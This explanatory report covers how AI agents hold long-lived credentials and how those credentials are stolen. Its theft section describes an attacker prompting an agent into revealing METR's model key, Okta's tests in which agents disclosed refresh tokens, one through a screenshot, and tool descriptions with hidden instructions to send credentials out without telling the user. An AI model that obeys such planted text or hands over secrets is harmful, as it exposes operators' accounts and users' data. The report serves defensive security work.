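# Long-lived credentials held by autonomous AI systems: theft, validation and automatic revocation

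## What credentials do AI agents hold, and how do they stop working?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and outside services, often without a person watching. To use a service, it needs a credential, such as a key, token, password or certificate, that the service accepts as proof of authorization. Some agents run unattended for days or months, and their operators often give them long-lived credentials, which work for weeks or years or until someone cancels them. This is convenient, but most such credentials let anyone with a copy do what the agent could do. Operators can make a copy less useful, keep checking whether services should still accept the credential, and cancel it automatically when something looks wrong.

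An AI agent can need five credentials for even a simple job. For example, an agent that runs on a company's support mailbox might read incoming mail in a Gmail account, send the text to a language model hosted by an outside provider, and open tickets in a ticketing system on the company's own network.

### The mailbox agent's credentials

The simplest credential an agent holds is the API key for its language model, a long random string that it attaches to every call. The model provider is both the issuer, which creates a credential and can cancel it, and the relying service, which decides whether to accept it.

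Access to the mailbox is harder to arrange because the mail belongs to a person. The support manager could give the agent her password, and applications once worked this way. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) points out that the application then has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs, and that the owner cannot cut off one application without cutting off all of them. OAuth replaces the password with tokens that an authorization server issues for a limited purpose. Google uses OAuth for Gmail and its other services, and the sequence for the mailbox agent is roughly as follows.

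1. The company registers the agent with Google and receives a client ID, which is public, and a client secret, which is not.
2. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to Google. She logs in and consents to particular permissions, or "scopes", in this case reading mail.
3. Google returns a code, and the agent exchanges it for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The agent presents the access token to Gmail with each request.
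5. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to Google's authorization server, together with its client ID and secret, and receives a new access token.

Step 5 is the one that matters for an agent running overnight. *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers* (Jacobsen, 2022) explains that the renewal needs no prompt and works when the user is not present.

The agent uses a certificate for the ticketing system, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain program. The company's own certificate authority issues it. The agent proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data.

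| Credential | Issuer | Who accepts it | Usual lifetime | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Model provider | Model provider | Until someone cancels it | Call the model on the company's account |
| Access token | Google's authorization server | Gmail | About an hour | Read the mailbox until the token expires |
| Refresh token | Google's authorization server | The authorization server only | Days to indefinite | Obtain new access tokens, given the client secret as well |
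| Client secret | Google, at registration | The authorization server only | Until someone changes it | Little against the mailbox alone; lasting access together with a refresh token |
| Certificate with private key | Company's certificate authority | Internal services that trust that authority | Hours to years | Pose as the agent and open or read tickets |

The API key is the crudest of the five credentials. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an API key does not prove who is calling and typically gives access to an entire service, without limiting what the agent may do there.

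Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that the OAuth standard describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting" but sets no rule for how long they last. Many authorization servers have since shortened these lifetimes, partly because mail and health data seem too sensitive for indefinite access. Google's refresh tokens last seven days while an application with outside users is still in "testing" status, unless it asks only for basic profile data. Nango, a vendor of integration software, says that tokens for applications in production stop working after six months without use, or after a password reset if they cover Gmail. Neither condition would apply to an agent that refreshes every hour for a manager who doesn't reset her password, so its token may well have no end date in practice.

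The client secret in the table is usually not enough to give a thief access to the mailbox, because the thief still lacks the manager's grant. But OAuth also lets an application use its own credentials to obtain tokens for resources it controls, and there the secret alone is enough. In software that people install on their own machines, the secret is in the program's code, and Google says that nobody treats it as secret there. A thief who steals a refresh token from such a program therefore faces much less of an obstacle to using it.

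The certificate is public, so only its private key needs guarding. Certificate lifetimes vary because issuers work differently. Some give an operator a key pair to store for years. Others check properties of the running process and then give it a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to store a lasting secret. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classes this second kind as a workload identity. Credential types can also be combined. With a Google service account, which belongs to an application and involves no user consent, the program signs a request with its private key and gets an ordinary access token in return, and a thief with the private key could do the same.

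### Bearer and sender-constrained credentials

Most of these credentials are bearer credentials: they work for anyone who presents them. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard on bearer tokens, define the type by exactly that property. A request from the mailbox agent with a bearer token might look like this:

```
GET /messages HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example.com
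Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
```

The last line is the request's only proof of authorization. If it appears in a log file, anyone who reads the log can send the same request from another computer, and nothing in the request lets the mail service tell the two callers apart. Jones and Hardt therefore advise issuers to limit bearer tokens to an hour or less, and their sample server response gives the token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds.

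A sender-constrained credential works only together with a private key that the rightful caller holds. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one way to do this. When the agent asks for a token it also sends its public key, and the authorization server ties the token to that key. From then on each request needs a freshly signed proof:

```
GET /messages HTTP/1.1
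Host: mail.example.com
Authorization: DPoP Kz~8mXK1EalYznwH-LC-1fBAo.4Ljp~zsPE_NeO.gxU
DPoP: [signed proof]
```

Decoded, the body of the proof is short:

```
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://mail.example.com/messages",
  "iat": 1562262618,
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"
}
```

The proof contains the request's method and address, the time at which the agent made the proof, a unique identifier, and a hash of the access token. The mail service verifies the signature and checks that the method and address match the request, that the proof is recent, that the hash matches the token, and that the token is bound to the signing key. A thief who has only the token cannot sign a valid proof. If the thief also copies a proof, it works only for that method and address and only for a short time, and the service can refuse an identifier it has already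 seen.

DPoP protects a token only if every service that accepts the token enforces it. Fett and colleagues concede that a service that doesn't support DPoP would most likely accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. They also leave out of scope an attacker who runs code inside the client, because that code can use the real key to sign anything. If the private key is an ordinary file stored beside the token, a thief can take both.

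The same weakness affects the mailbox agent's refresh token. The token is nominally sender-constrained, since Google's server rejects it without the client secret. But the secret is also a string, and if both are stored in one configuration file, the constraint does little to stop anyone who can read that file.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

A credential expires at a time its issuer set in advance, so a stolen one stops working even if nobody notices the theft. A thief who has only the access token loses access when it expires, but one who also has the refresh token and the client secret can get a new access token, just as the agent does.

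Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and retiring the old one. To rotate the model key, the company creates a second key, moves the agent over to it, and deletes the first. If the company skips the deletion, both keys work, and a thief who has the first can keep using it. Some authorization servers rotate refresh tokens automatically, issuing a new one at each renewal.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. The manager can revoke the agent's credential by removing the agent from her Google account. Revocation can also happen by accident, because Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID, and creating one more invalidates the oldest without warning.

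Rotating one credential can disable another. Suppose the company's agent serves forty mailboxes and somebody steals all forty refresh tokens. Hardt recommends changing the client secret, which is much faster than revoking all the tokens. The stolen refresh tokens then fail because the thief cannot supply the new secret, while the agent can keep using the same tokens without any manager having to consent again. Access tokens that the thief has already obtained may keep working until they expire.

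A stolen credential's exposure window is the time from its theft until no service accepts it. How quickly revocation closes that window depends partly on the form of the token. An access token can be a reference that the relying service has to look up, or it can contain its own terms, signed by the issuer. A service can read the signed terms without contacting the issuer, so it may not learn that the issuer has revoked the token.

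An agent may not be able to tell whether its access token has expired or been revoked, because the bearer token standard uses the error "invalid_token" for both. The agent may then request a new access token and try again. If its refresh token is no longer valid either, that request fails with "invalid_grant", and somebody has to authorize the agent again. A valid token that does not cover the request produces the error "insufficient_scope", for example when an agent with permission only to read mail tries to send it.

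### Two senses of validation

People use "validation" for two checks that can give different results. The first tests whether the credential works, which means it must be genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, and, if it is sender-constrained, accompanied by the right key. The second tests whether the holder should still have the access it gives.

Watson's draft gives refresh tokens and the authorizations behind them separate expiry times. It defines a refresh token as a means of getting access tokens under an existing permission; the token does not grant or renew that permission. In the draft's example, a user authorizes an application for 10 days, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least every 7 days. At the start, the server reports 7 days left on the token and 10 on the authorization. If the application exchanges the token on day 2, the new one lasts 7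 days, with 8 left on the authorization. If it makes an exchange on day 7, the new token lasts only 3 days, because the draft does not allow a refresh token to outlast its authorization. If the application waits until day 8 to exchange its first token, the server refuses it, even though the user's permission has two days left.

The danger is that a credential can keep working after the reason for granting it has ended. For example, the company ends the mailbox project but forgets to revoke the model key, or the support manager changes jobs and nobody withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox. The credential still passes every technical check, as does a working copy used by a thief who never had any right to access.

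In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the research on agents' permissions, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. The manager let the agent read her mail so that it could open tickets, but the same token, with the same scope, would also let it search the mailbox for letters about salaries. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the system decide at each tool call whose authority the agent is using and for what task. This requires much more information than OAuth scopes express, and the decision gets harder when one agent hands part of its work to another. This creates a delegation chain, a series of agents and services through which a single grant of authority passes.

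### How an agent differs from an ordinary background program

Companies have run unattended programs with stored credentials for decades, and nearly everything above applies to them too. A nightly script that copies support mail into tickets could hold the same five credentials, or four if it did not call a model. But the script makes the calls a programmer wrote, in the order they were written, while an agent works out its own steps from a goal. NIST warns that an agent may probe several routes to that goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that correctly identifies an agent does not guarantee what the agent will do next. This makes normal use harder for a defender to recognize. A sudden search of old mail would be suspicious from a script, but an agent may just be trying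 to answer a customer.

The agent also reads text from strangers and may act on it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an inbox, which is both a resource to protect and a source of hostile instructions, since anybody can send a message written to steer the agent (prompt injection). The attacker then needs no copy of any credential, because the agent makes the requests itself with its own valid tokens. Sender-constrained tokens do not prevent this, because the rightful key signs every proof.

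An agent may be able to read its own credentials. If the model key is in a file that the agent's tools can open, the agent can load it into the model's input like any other text, and from there it can end up in a log, a ticket or a reply to a customer. A script also has the key, but it puts the key only where its programmer decided. An operator can keep the key out of the model's input by having a separate component hold it and attach it to outgoing requests.

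## Why do continuously running agents hold credentials that last?

The mailbox agent may have to read mail at three in the morning, six months after the support manager consented, so her permission has to last that long. That doesn't mean any single credential has to work for six months. A company can hire a cleaner for five years and still give her the building key each evening and take it back each morning.

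Lasting authority is a standing decision, kept on record by the issuer, that an agent may do something. A lasting secret is a string or private key stored on the agent's side that works for weeks or years. A thief who breaks into the agent's computer can copy the secret, but can't copy an entry in the issuer's records. Most of the usual reasons for long-lived credentials justify only lasting authority, not a lasting secret.

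### Absent users, long tasks, crashes and night runs

An unattended agent has nobody to log in for it. According to Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, agents that run as background services in a company's cloud often start on a schedule or in response to an event. They can't use a human's identity, so the company has to create one for them. The agent also needs authority attached to that identity. The manager has already given her consent, so at three in the morning the agent only needs to prove that it is the program she approved. The refresh token, a lasting secret, provides that proof, but in principle any other proof that Google accepted would also work.

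People can use passkeys, a stronger alternative to stored passwords. A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer can keep in secure hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that agents cannot use passkeys directly, because each use requires a human gesture. A coding agent on a developer's computer instead inherits whatever credentials it finds there, such as a GitHub access token or a cloud service login.

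Some tasks also outlast access tokens. A 30-day task that uses one-hour tokens needs 720 of them. Software can easily renew them automatically, so a long task doesn't justify a 30-day access token. But the agent has to prove at each renewal that it is authorized, and the refresh token and client secret it uses as proof usually have to last as long as the task.

Crashes are a better reason to store a credential. An agent that keeps its refresh token only in memory loses it in a crash, and the manager then has to consent again. Operators can avoid this by writing the token to disk. If the server rotates refresh tokens, the agent must also save each new one promptly, or it may restart with one the server has already retired. Instead of storing the token, the agent could in principle prove its identity again after a restart and get what it needs from another system.

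An agent that runs on a nightly schedule has even less need for long-lived credentials. If it runs for 20 minutes each night, it uses its access for 1.4% of the day, while a stored key works all day. The scheduler needs lasting permission to start the agent, but the agent needs credentials only while it runs. NIST observes that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents, but that not all of them realize the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

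### The bootstrap problem

An agent that fetches short-lived credentials must first prove who it is, and that proof can itself be a stored secret. Suppose the company moves all the mailbox agent's credentials into a vault, a server that keeps secrets and releases them to approved callers. The simplest way to identify the agent to the vault is to put a vault token in the agent's configuration file, but then the company has replaced several stored secrets with one that gives access to all of them.

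Moving that token somewhere else only repeats the problem. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), from an open-source project on identity for running programs, gives a typical chain:

1. The database password is in a vault.
2. A token unlocks the vault.
3. The company's build system, which assembles and deploys software, delivers the token.
4. The build system logs in with a password.

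The credential at the bottom of the chain is called "secret zero". SPIFFE's *Solving the Bottom Turtle* explains why the chain has no natural end: managing secrets requires access control, access control requires identity, and proving identity requires a secret. The title refers to an old joke in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. An extra layer can still be useful, for example if fewer people can reach the build system than can read the agent's files, but it doesn't remove the stored secret.

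The regress of needing one secret to obtain another ends only when the platform running a program can identify it without a secret. A cloud or container platform can do this because it started the program itself. *Workload Identity Practices*, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft by Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, describes how many platforms give each program a signed token that identifies it. The program can then exchange this token for other credentials. The platform's own signing key is still a lasting secret, but the agent doesn't need to hold it.

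This also works after most crashes. Kasselman's slides for a standards meeting, *SPIFFE at the BotAuth BoF*, explain that SPIFFE issues short-lived credentials after checking the software, hardware and environment, and rotates them automatically. A restarted program can go through the same checks again, so it doesn't need to recover an old credential.

The platform can identify the program that is calling, but it can't determine what the support manager agreed to. Surapani and colleagues, who call the problem the "bootstrap paradox", recommend that the first credential only identify the program and that the system decide separately, at each request, what the program may do. Otherwise the first credential becomes a universal secret, like the vault token.

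Some agents also run on platforms that can't confirm their identity. Ganesan considers workload identity a poor fit for developers' laptops, and Surapani and colleagues list proof of identity outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem. This may affect many agents. Token Security reports that 68.6% of the agents it found among its customers run on employees' own machines, although a person usually starts those. Ganesan proposes keeping each agent's private key in the computer's security chip. The key could last for months, and a thief who copied every file on the disk wouldn't get it. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation.

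### Services that accept only static keys

Even a good proof of identity works only if the service accepts either the proof itself or tokens the agent can obtain with it. If the service accepts only a static key, someone has to store that key.

Most counts of how common this is concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 candidates through two cybersecurity search engines and identified 7,973 live servers by sending each candidate the protocol's opening message. They manually checked 100 of the 7,973 and found one false positive. *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers a smaller group of internet-facing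 servers, and Ganesan cites an analysis of open-source ones. Leung (2025), in *Securing agentic AI*, gives figures from the identity company Okta on plugins that connect security applications to Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Sample | Static key, token or password | OAuth | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Live remote MCP servers | 7,973 | 29% | 30% | 41% |
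| *Exposed by Design* | Internet-facing MCP servers | 414 | Not given | 8% | Not given |
| Analysis cited by Ganesan | Open-source MCP servers | 5,205 | 53% | 8.5% | 12% need no credentials |
| Leung | Copilot plugin manifests on GitHub | Not given | 95% | 5% | Not given |

Okta's 95% consists of 75% static API keys and 20% usernames and passwords. The figures date from August 2025 and are hard to interpret without a sample size. Okta also sells the kind of product that would replace those keys. The count by Zhou and colleagues deserves more weight because they work at universities and describe their method in detail. Of the 4,740 servers in their data that required authentication, 49% relied on a static token or key. The much lower OAuth share in *Exposed by Design* may come from how its servers were selected, but in either case an operator who connects an agent to several MCP servers will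 probably need a static key for some of them.

The owners of these servers could often have used OAuth instead of static keys. Zhou and colleagues say that MCP's first version did not require remote servers to authenticate callers, but that a March 2025 revision made OAuth the mandatory framework for authentication over the web. They add that static keys are common where a server has a single user or somebody sets up access by hand. In those cases, OAuth's login and consent steps may seem like a lot of trouble. An agent's operator has to use a static key if the server's owner has chosen to require one.

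The operator can still keep the key away from the model by storing the key in a separate component, as Ganesan does with a broker for such services, but this does not shorten the key's lifetime.

### Speed and convenience

NIST attributes the use of static keys mostly to haste. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NIST project on agent identity and received over 600 formal responses. NIST's later post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), draws on those responses. It describes companies that want to show a return on their AI spending and often find that a long-lived key is the fastest way to get a prototype working. People also share their logins with agents, or run agents under their own accounts, because it is convenient. NIST expects this to continue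 for consumer services until the secure method is also the easy one. The post gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much each reason matters.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Asked how long it takes to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 17% said less than a day, 23% said one to three days, and 27% said four days or more. Most of the rest were unsure. Baron suggests that long-lived credentials become a "pragmatic" shortcut when the work takes several days. This interpretation is plausible, since pasting in a key takes a minute.

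Token Security's data support the same explanation, though they concern a different kind of agent. The company studied "agentic chatbots", which are chatbots that employees have connected to company systems, and found that 51% of their external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. A person typically builds such a chatbot in a few clicks and then prompts it directly. Since that person could log in, the absence of a user can't explain the hard-coded credentials. Some of the services may not support OAuth. But Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, interviewed in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, mainly blames speed and convenience, along with unclear ownership, and adds that most business users who set up agents don't understand OAuth.

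Token Security also found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had active access. These chatbots have no task to finish or crash to recover from, so they don't need lasting authority, let alone a lasting secret. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* calls this pattern "ephemeral project, permanent credential". Both percentages come from the environments of Token Security's own customers, and the company, which sells identity products for agents, gives no sample size. They suggest only that the problem is common among those customers.

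### Why keys stay in place after the prototype

A prototype's key could still have a short life if somebody replaced it once the agent went into service. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents said their agents' credentials rotate continuously or with each use, 9% said they rotate them rarely or never, and 33% did not know. Aembit, which sells credential management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

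The SANS Institute, a security training organization, ran a more independent survey. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) states that sponsors had no role in its design, data collection or analysis. Only 8% of organizations rotate more than three quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59% rotate fewer than half. The question covered machine credentials of every kind, so we can't tell whether agents' credentials are rotated more or less often than those of older programs. Still, the results suggest that organizations do neglect rotation, as identity vendors with products to sell have claimed.

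Organizations avoid rotating credentials because they fear that it will break service accounts and cause an outage, according to a SANS survey of over 500 security professionals described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The worry is reasonable where several programs share an account, because whoever changes the key has to update all of them and may not have a list. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents said that their agents use shared or generic service accounts. Separate accounts would make rotation less risky, so the problem comes partly from the earlier shortcut of sharing accounts.

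### Necessities and choices

The mailbox agent needs the manager's permission to last, and under Google's ordinary OAuth flow somebody has to keep a refresh token and client secret for as long as the agent works unattended. If the model provider accepts only API keys, somebody has to keep one of those too. The company can choose whether the agent itself can read these credentials. For the ticketing certificate, the company controls both the issuer and the service, so it doesn't need a private key that lasts for years if the agent runs on a platform that can confirm its identity. On an employee's laptop, the company may have no such platform. Some lasting proof of the agent's identity then has to stay on the machine, preferably in hardware that won't release it.

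## How are agents' credentials stolen, and what are they used for?

The proof an agent needs in order to keep working has to be somewhere, and its location largely decides how a thief can get it. If the agent itself can read a key, anyone who can talk the agent into repeating the key can have it. If an outside company holds the token, a thief can break into that company, and the operator's own precautions make little difference. The mailbox agent's credentials could be in any of these places:

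| Where the credential is | Example for the mailbox agent | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | A refresh token that the agent's tools can open | A way to send the agent text |
| In a configuration file | The model key, pasted into a settings file | A copy of the file |
| In a log or transcript | An access token in a record of requests | Permission to read the record |
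| In a gateway | Keys for several model providers | Control of one server |
| On a machine that runs outside software | Any secret on that machine | An operator who installs a malicious package |
| At an outside company | Refresh tokens for many customers' mailboxes | A break-in at that company |

### Credentials that an agent can disclose

In March 2026 a thief got a model key from an AI agent by asking for it. The key belonged to METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR (2026) describes the theft in detail.

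One of METR's researchers was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud and had built a web dashboard for them, mostly with AI-written code. The dashboard was intentionally reachable from the internet, but visitors were supposed to log in with Google. The login check failed open, so when it stopped working, the dashboard let everyone in. The failure was silent, and the dashboard stayed open for several days.

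METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then got an agent on the dashboard to reveal its API key for the model provider by prompting it, and added their own login to the machine. They used the key for three weeks on publicly available models, which would have cost about $600,000 if the provider had not given METR the credits for free.

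METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

1. Its staff regularly run experiments that use huge amounts of computation. They were also used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of which had nothing to do with high usage.
2. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users when the provider was turning requests away for exceeding a limit.
3. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget ran out, and at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on a key like this one.

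Eventually METR's staff realized that the jump in usage did not come from any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's machine. They revoked all the researcher's access, shut the machine down and replaced every credential on it. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and has tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not own.

The damage was mostly financial because the key worked only for public models. METR keeps keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to those keys. Hiding the key from the agent would have made the attacker's request fail, but an attacker with a login on the machine could probably still have stolen the key from the machine's files.

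*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests that Okta, the identity company, ran to see when an agent will disclose a credential. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often control through a chat app such as Telegram. Kirk and Daly connected it to several language models and tried to get secrets out of it.

In Kirk and Daly's most alarming result, an agent gave away its credentials without being attacked. They built a website for a fictitious pie business and told the agent to fill in its inquiry form. In the email field, the agent entered every credential it had, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. The agent ran on a small model that its makers had deliberately left without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how the models most companies use would behave.

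Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models did better, but still gave secrets away. When the testers asked one agent for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, it provided the token, then warned that posting it in Telegram was a security risk and advised the user to revoke it. A refresh token would be the most damaging string for the mailbox agent to disclose, at least if the client secret were in the same place. In another test, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. They persuaded the agent to display a token on the computer's screen instead of in the chat. After a restart had cleared the conversation from the agent's memory, it sent them a screenshot showing the token.

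In other tests the agents refused. One said it had live credentials in its context and would not write code that would expose them. Another became so suspicious that it declined to explain how the software stored a session token, although that information was public. Kirk and Daly don't report how often each outcome occurred, so the tests show that a well-guarded model can disclose credentials, but not how likely it is to do so.

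In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says that tricking an agent takes "long and slow" work. That gives some protection to an agent that only a few known people can message, but less to the mailbox agent, since any stranger can write to it as many times as they like. Kirk advises limiting what an agent can reach and not counting on the model's refusals. Okta sells products for doing that, but the reasoning is still sound, because an agent can't repeat a secret that never enters its input.

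The text that gets an agent to disclose its credentials can also come from a tool. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), an article on Amazon's network of decoy servers, describes an attempt in August 2026 to plant false tool descriptions on a decoy MCP server. Hidden instructions in the descriptions told any agent that connected to send its credentials to an outside server and not to show the message to the user. Amazon thinks the attacker was only testing the technique. No agent loaded the descriptions, and the attacker deleted the files afterwards.

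### Configuration files and published code

Thieves can steal an agent's credentials by copying a configuration file that contains them, without having to persuade the agent to do anything. Developers often publish such files by accident along with their code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, and 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services.

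The total rose by 34% in a year, but the number of public commits (saved changes to code) rose by 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit than the year before. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, much faster than commits. This could be because far more projects now use AI services and have a key to lose, rather than because developers have become more careless with these keys.

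GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. The other 91% may include cancelled keys and placeholders, but also working secrets, because GitGuardian can't test every type automatically. The company benefits from large numbers, so the confirmed count is better evidence than the total.

The developers who published these keys were often following instructions. GitGuardian notes that popular setup guides for MCP recommend putting API keys directly into configuration files or into the command that starts the server. Many MCP servers accept only a static key, so a developer who copies the guide's example has a working key in a plain text file, and may later upload it with the rest of the folder.

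Code written with the help of an AI agent seems to leak secrets more often. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It warns against blaming the tool, because a person still decides what to publish. Another possible explanation is that people who use Claude Code more often build software that calls AI services and therefore needs keys. The comparison doesn't separate these possibilities.

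A key can become dangerous after its owner publishes it, so a check on the day of publication might find nothing wrong. Digital Watch's *Google API keys exposed after Gemini privilege expansion* reports that Truffle Security, another company that makes a scanner for leaked secrets, found more than 2,800 live Google API keys in the public code of websites. Some developers had later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project as their published key without changing the old key's permissions. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then use Gemini on the developer's account.

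Files that feed an AI system can also leak credentials. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an attack, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which an intruder found working Amazon cloud keys in a public storage folder. The folder held documents that the victim's AI models used for reference. The intruder used the keys to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud account.

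Keeping code private means fewer people can see a key, but it may also make developers less careful. GitGuardian says that organizations' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hard-coded secrets. A thief who gets into an internal repository therefore has a good chance of finding keys to other systems.

### Logs, chats and transcripts

Secrets can also end up in logs where people don't expect them. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave logs of their prompts on the computers that run them, according to Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group. Talos collected many such logs from criminals' own tools and used them to study how the criminals work. It doesn't report that thieves took keys from logs, but if an agent has loaded a key into its input, the key may remain in the log long after the task is over, and a thief could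 find it there.

People put secrets into chats and tickets themselves. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira, and these leaks were more often critical than those found only in code. GitGuardian thinks this is because people paste credentials into messages when something is broken and a colleague needs access quickly. Agents can also ask users to share credentials in chat. In one of Okta's tests, OpenClaw needed access to an X account to set up a scheduled job and asked the user to type the login details into Telegram. The details would have been visible to Telegram and anyone else who could read the chat.

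Publishing or sharing transcripts can expose credentials if agents can read their own keys, because a transcript of a single careless step could contain one. In May 2026 METR discovered that a bug in its public transcript viewer let outsiders query unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain only data from public models, but some data from sensitive models had got into it by accident. An independent researcher reported the bug. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR doesn't mention credentials in the exposed data.

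### Gateways that pool keys

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and its model providers. It holds a key for each provider and attaches the right one to each request, so it can serve as the separate component that keeps a key out of an agent's input. But a gateway also gathers keys that would otherwise be spread across many applications, so a thief who takes it over can get all of them.

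In November 2026 Amazon reported that AI agents had been stealing keys from gateways on a large scale. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source framework that organizations can use to test their own defences. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how the agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took API keys from them, tested the keys, and added the working ones to a shared pool. The pooled keys then paid for the language models that ran the agents as they searched for more keys.

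The operators instructed the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. They also told the agents to skip government domains and targets in mainland China. The recorded targets include the gateways LiteLLM, One API and Veloera, and tools such as Dify and FastGPT for building AI applications.

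Amazon learned all this because the agents sent their operating memory to its decoy servers. The company runs these servers around the world, and they captured the requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to a summary by Moses on Amazon's security blog. Some decoys looked like services for reaching language models. An agent typically sends its instructions and recent history to the model with each request, so whoever runs the service can read them. Whoever runs the gateway for an honest company's agents can likewise read everything they send.

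The agents' notes are an unusually direct source, but an agent can be wrong about whether its attack succeeded. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stresses that not all of them were necessarily breached, and says it published the findings so that organizations could investigate for themselves. Cybernews treats the dates as the start and disruption of the campaign, while Moses gives them only as the period in which the decoys captured requests, so the thefts may have begun earlier.

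Amazon attributes the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China. Microsoft and Google have also described attackers using Artex or similar frameworks. An FBI alert on Artex summarizes 11 earlier reports and describes no new incident.

Amazon's decoys also recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Attempts against all other technologies rose by 80% over the same period. These were attempts on decoys, not successful thefts, and a few attackers with automated tools could account for much of the increase.

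Google found thieves organizing stolen keys in much the same way. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat intelligence group found an exposed server that criminals used to control their operations. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services, and had a dashboard for sorting and checking them. Google adds that the criminals behind such systems now also search the configuration files of AI development tools. Older data-stealing programs mostly looked for passwords and browser data.

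### Software the agent depends on

Agents and the programs around them use code written by strangers. If a developer installs a malicious package, the package can read whatever the developer's account can read, without having to get past a model's refusals. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. They stole AI keys and spread themselves by infecting other software that the developer releases.

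In November 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through software packages, stole credentials from the machines that installed them, and posted the credentials on GitHub. GitGuardian analyzed the data from 6,943 compromised machines and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine. Many appeared in several places, so the program collected 294,842 copies in all. About 59% of the machines were automated build systems rather than personal computers, so moving an agent's keys from a laptop to a build system doesn't necessarily make them safer.

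An agent's add-ons carry the same risk. Auth0, which belongs to Okta, explains that OpenClaw keeps its tokens for Gmail, GitHub, Slack and other services in one file, and that every add-on can read the whole file. An add-on that only needs to check a calendar can therefore take the GitHub token. If the mailbox agent worked like this, the company would have to trust every add-on's developer with the manager's mail.

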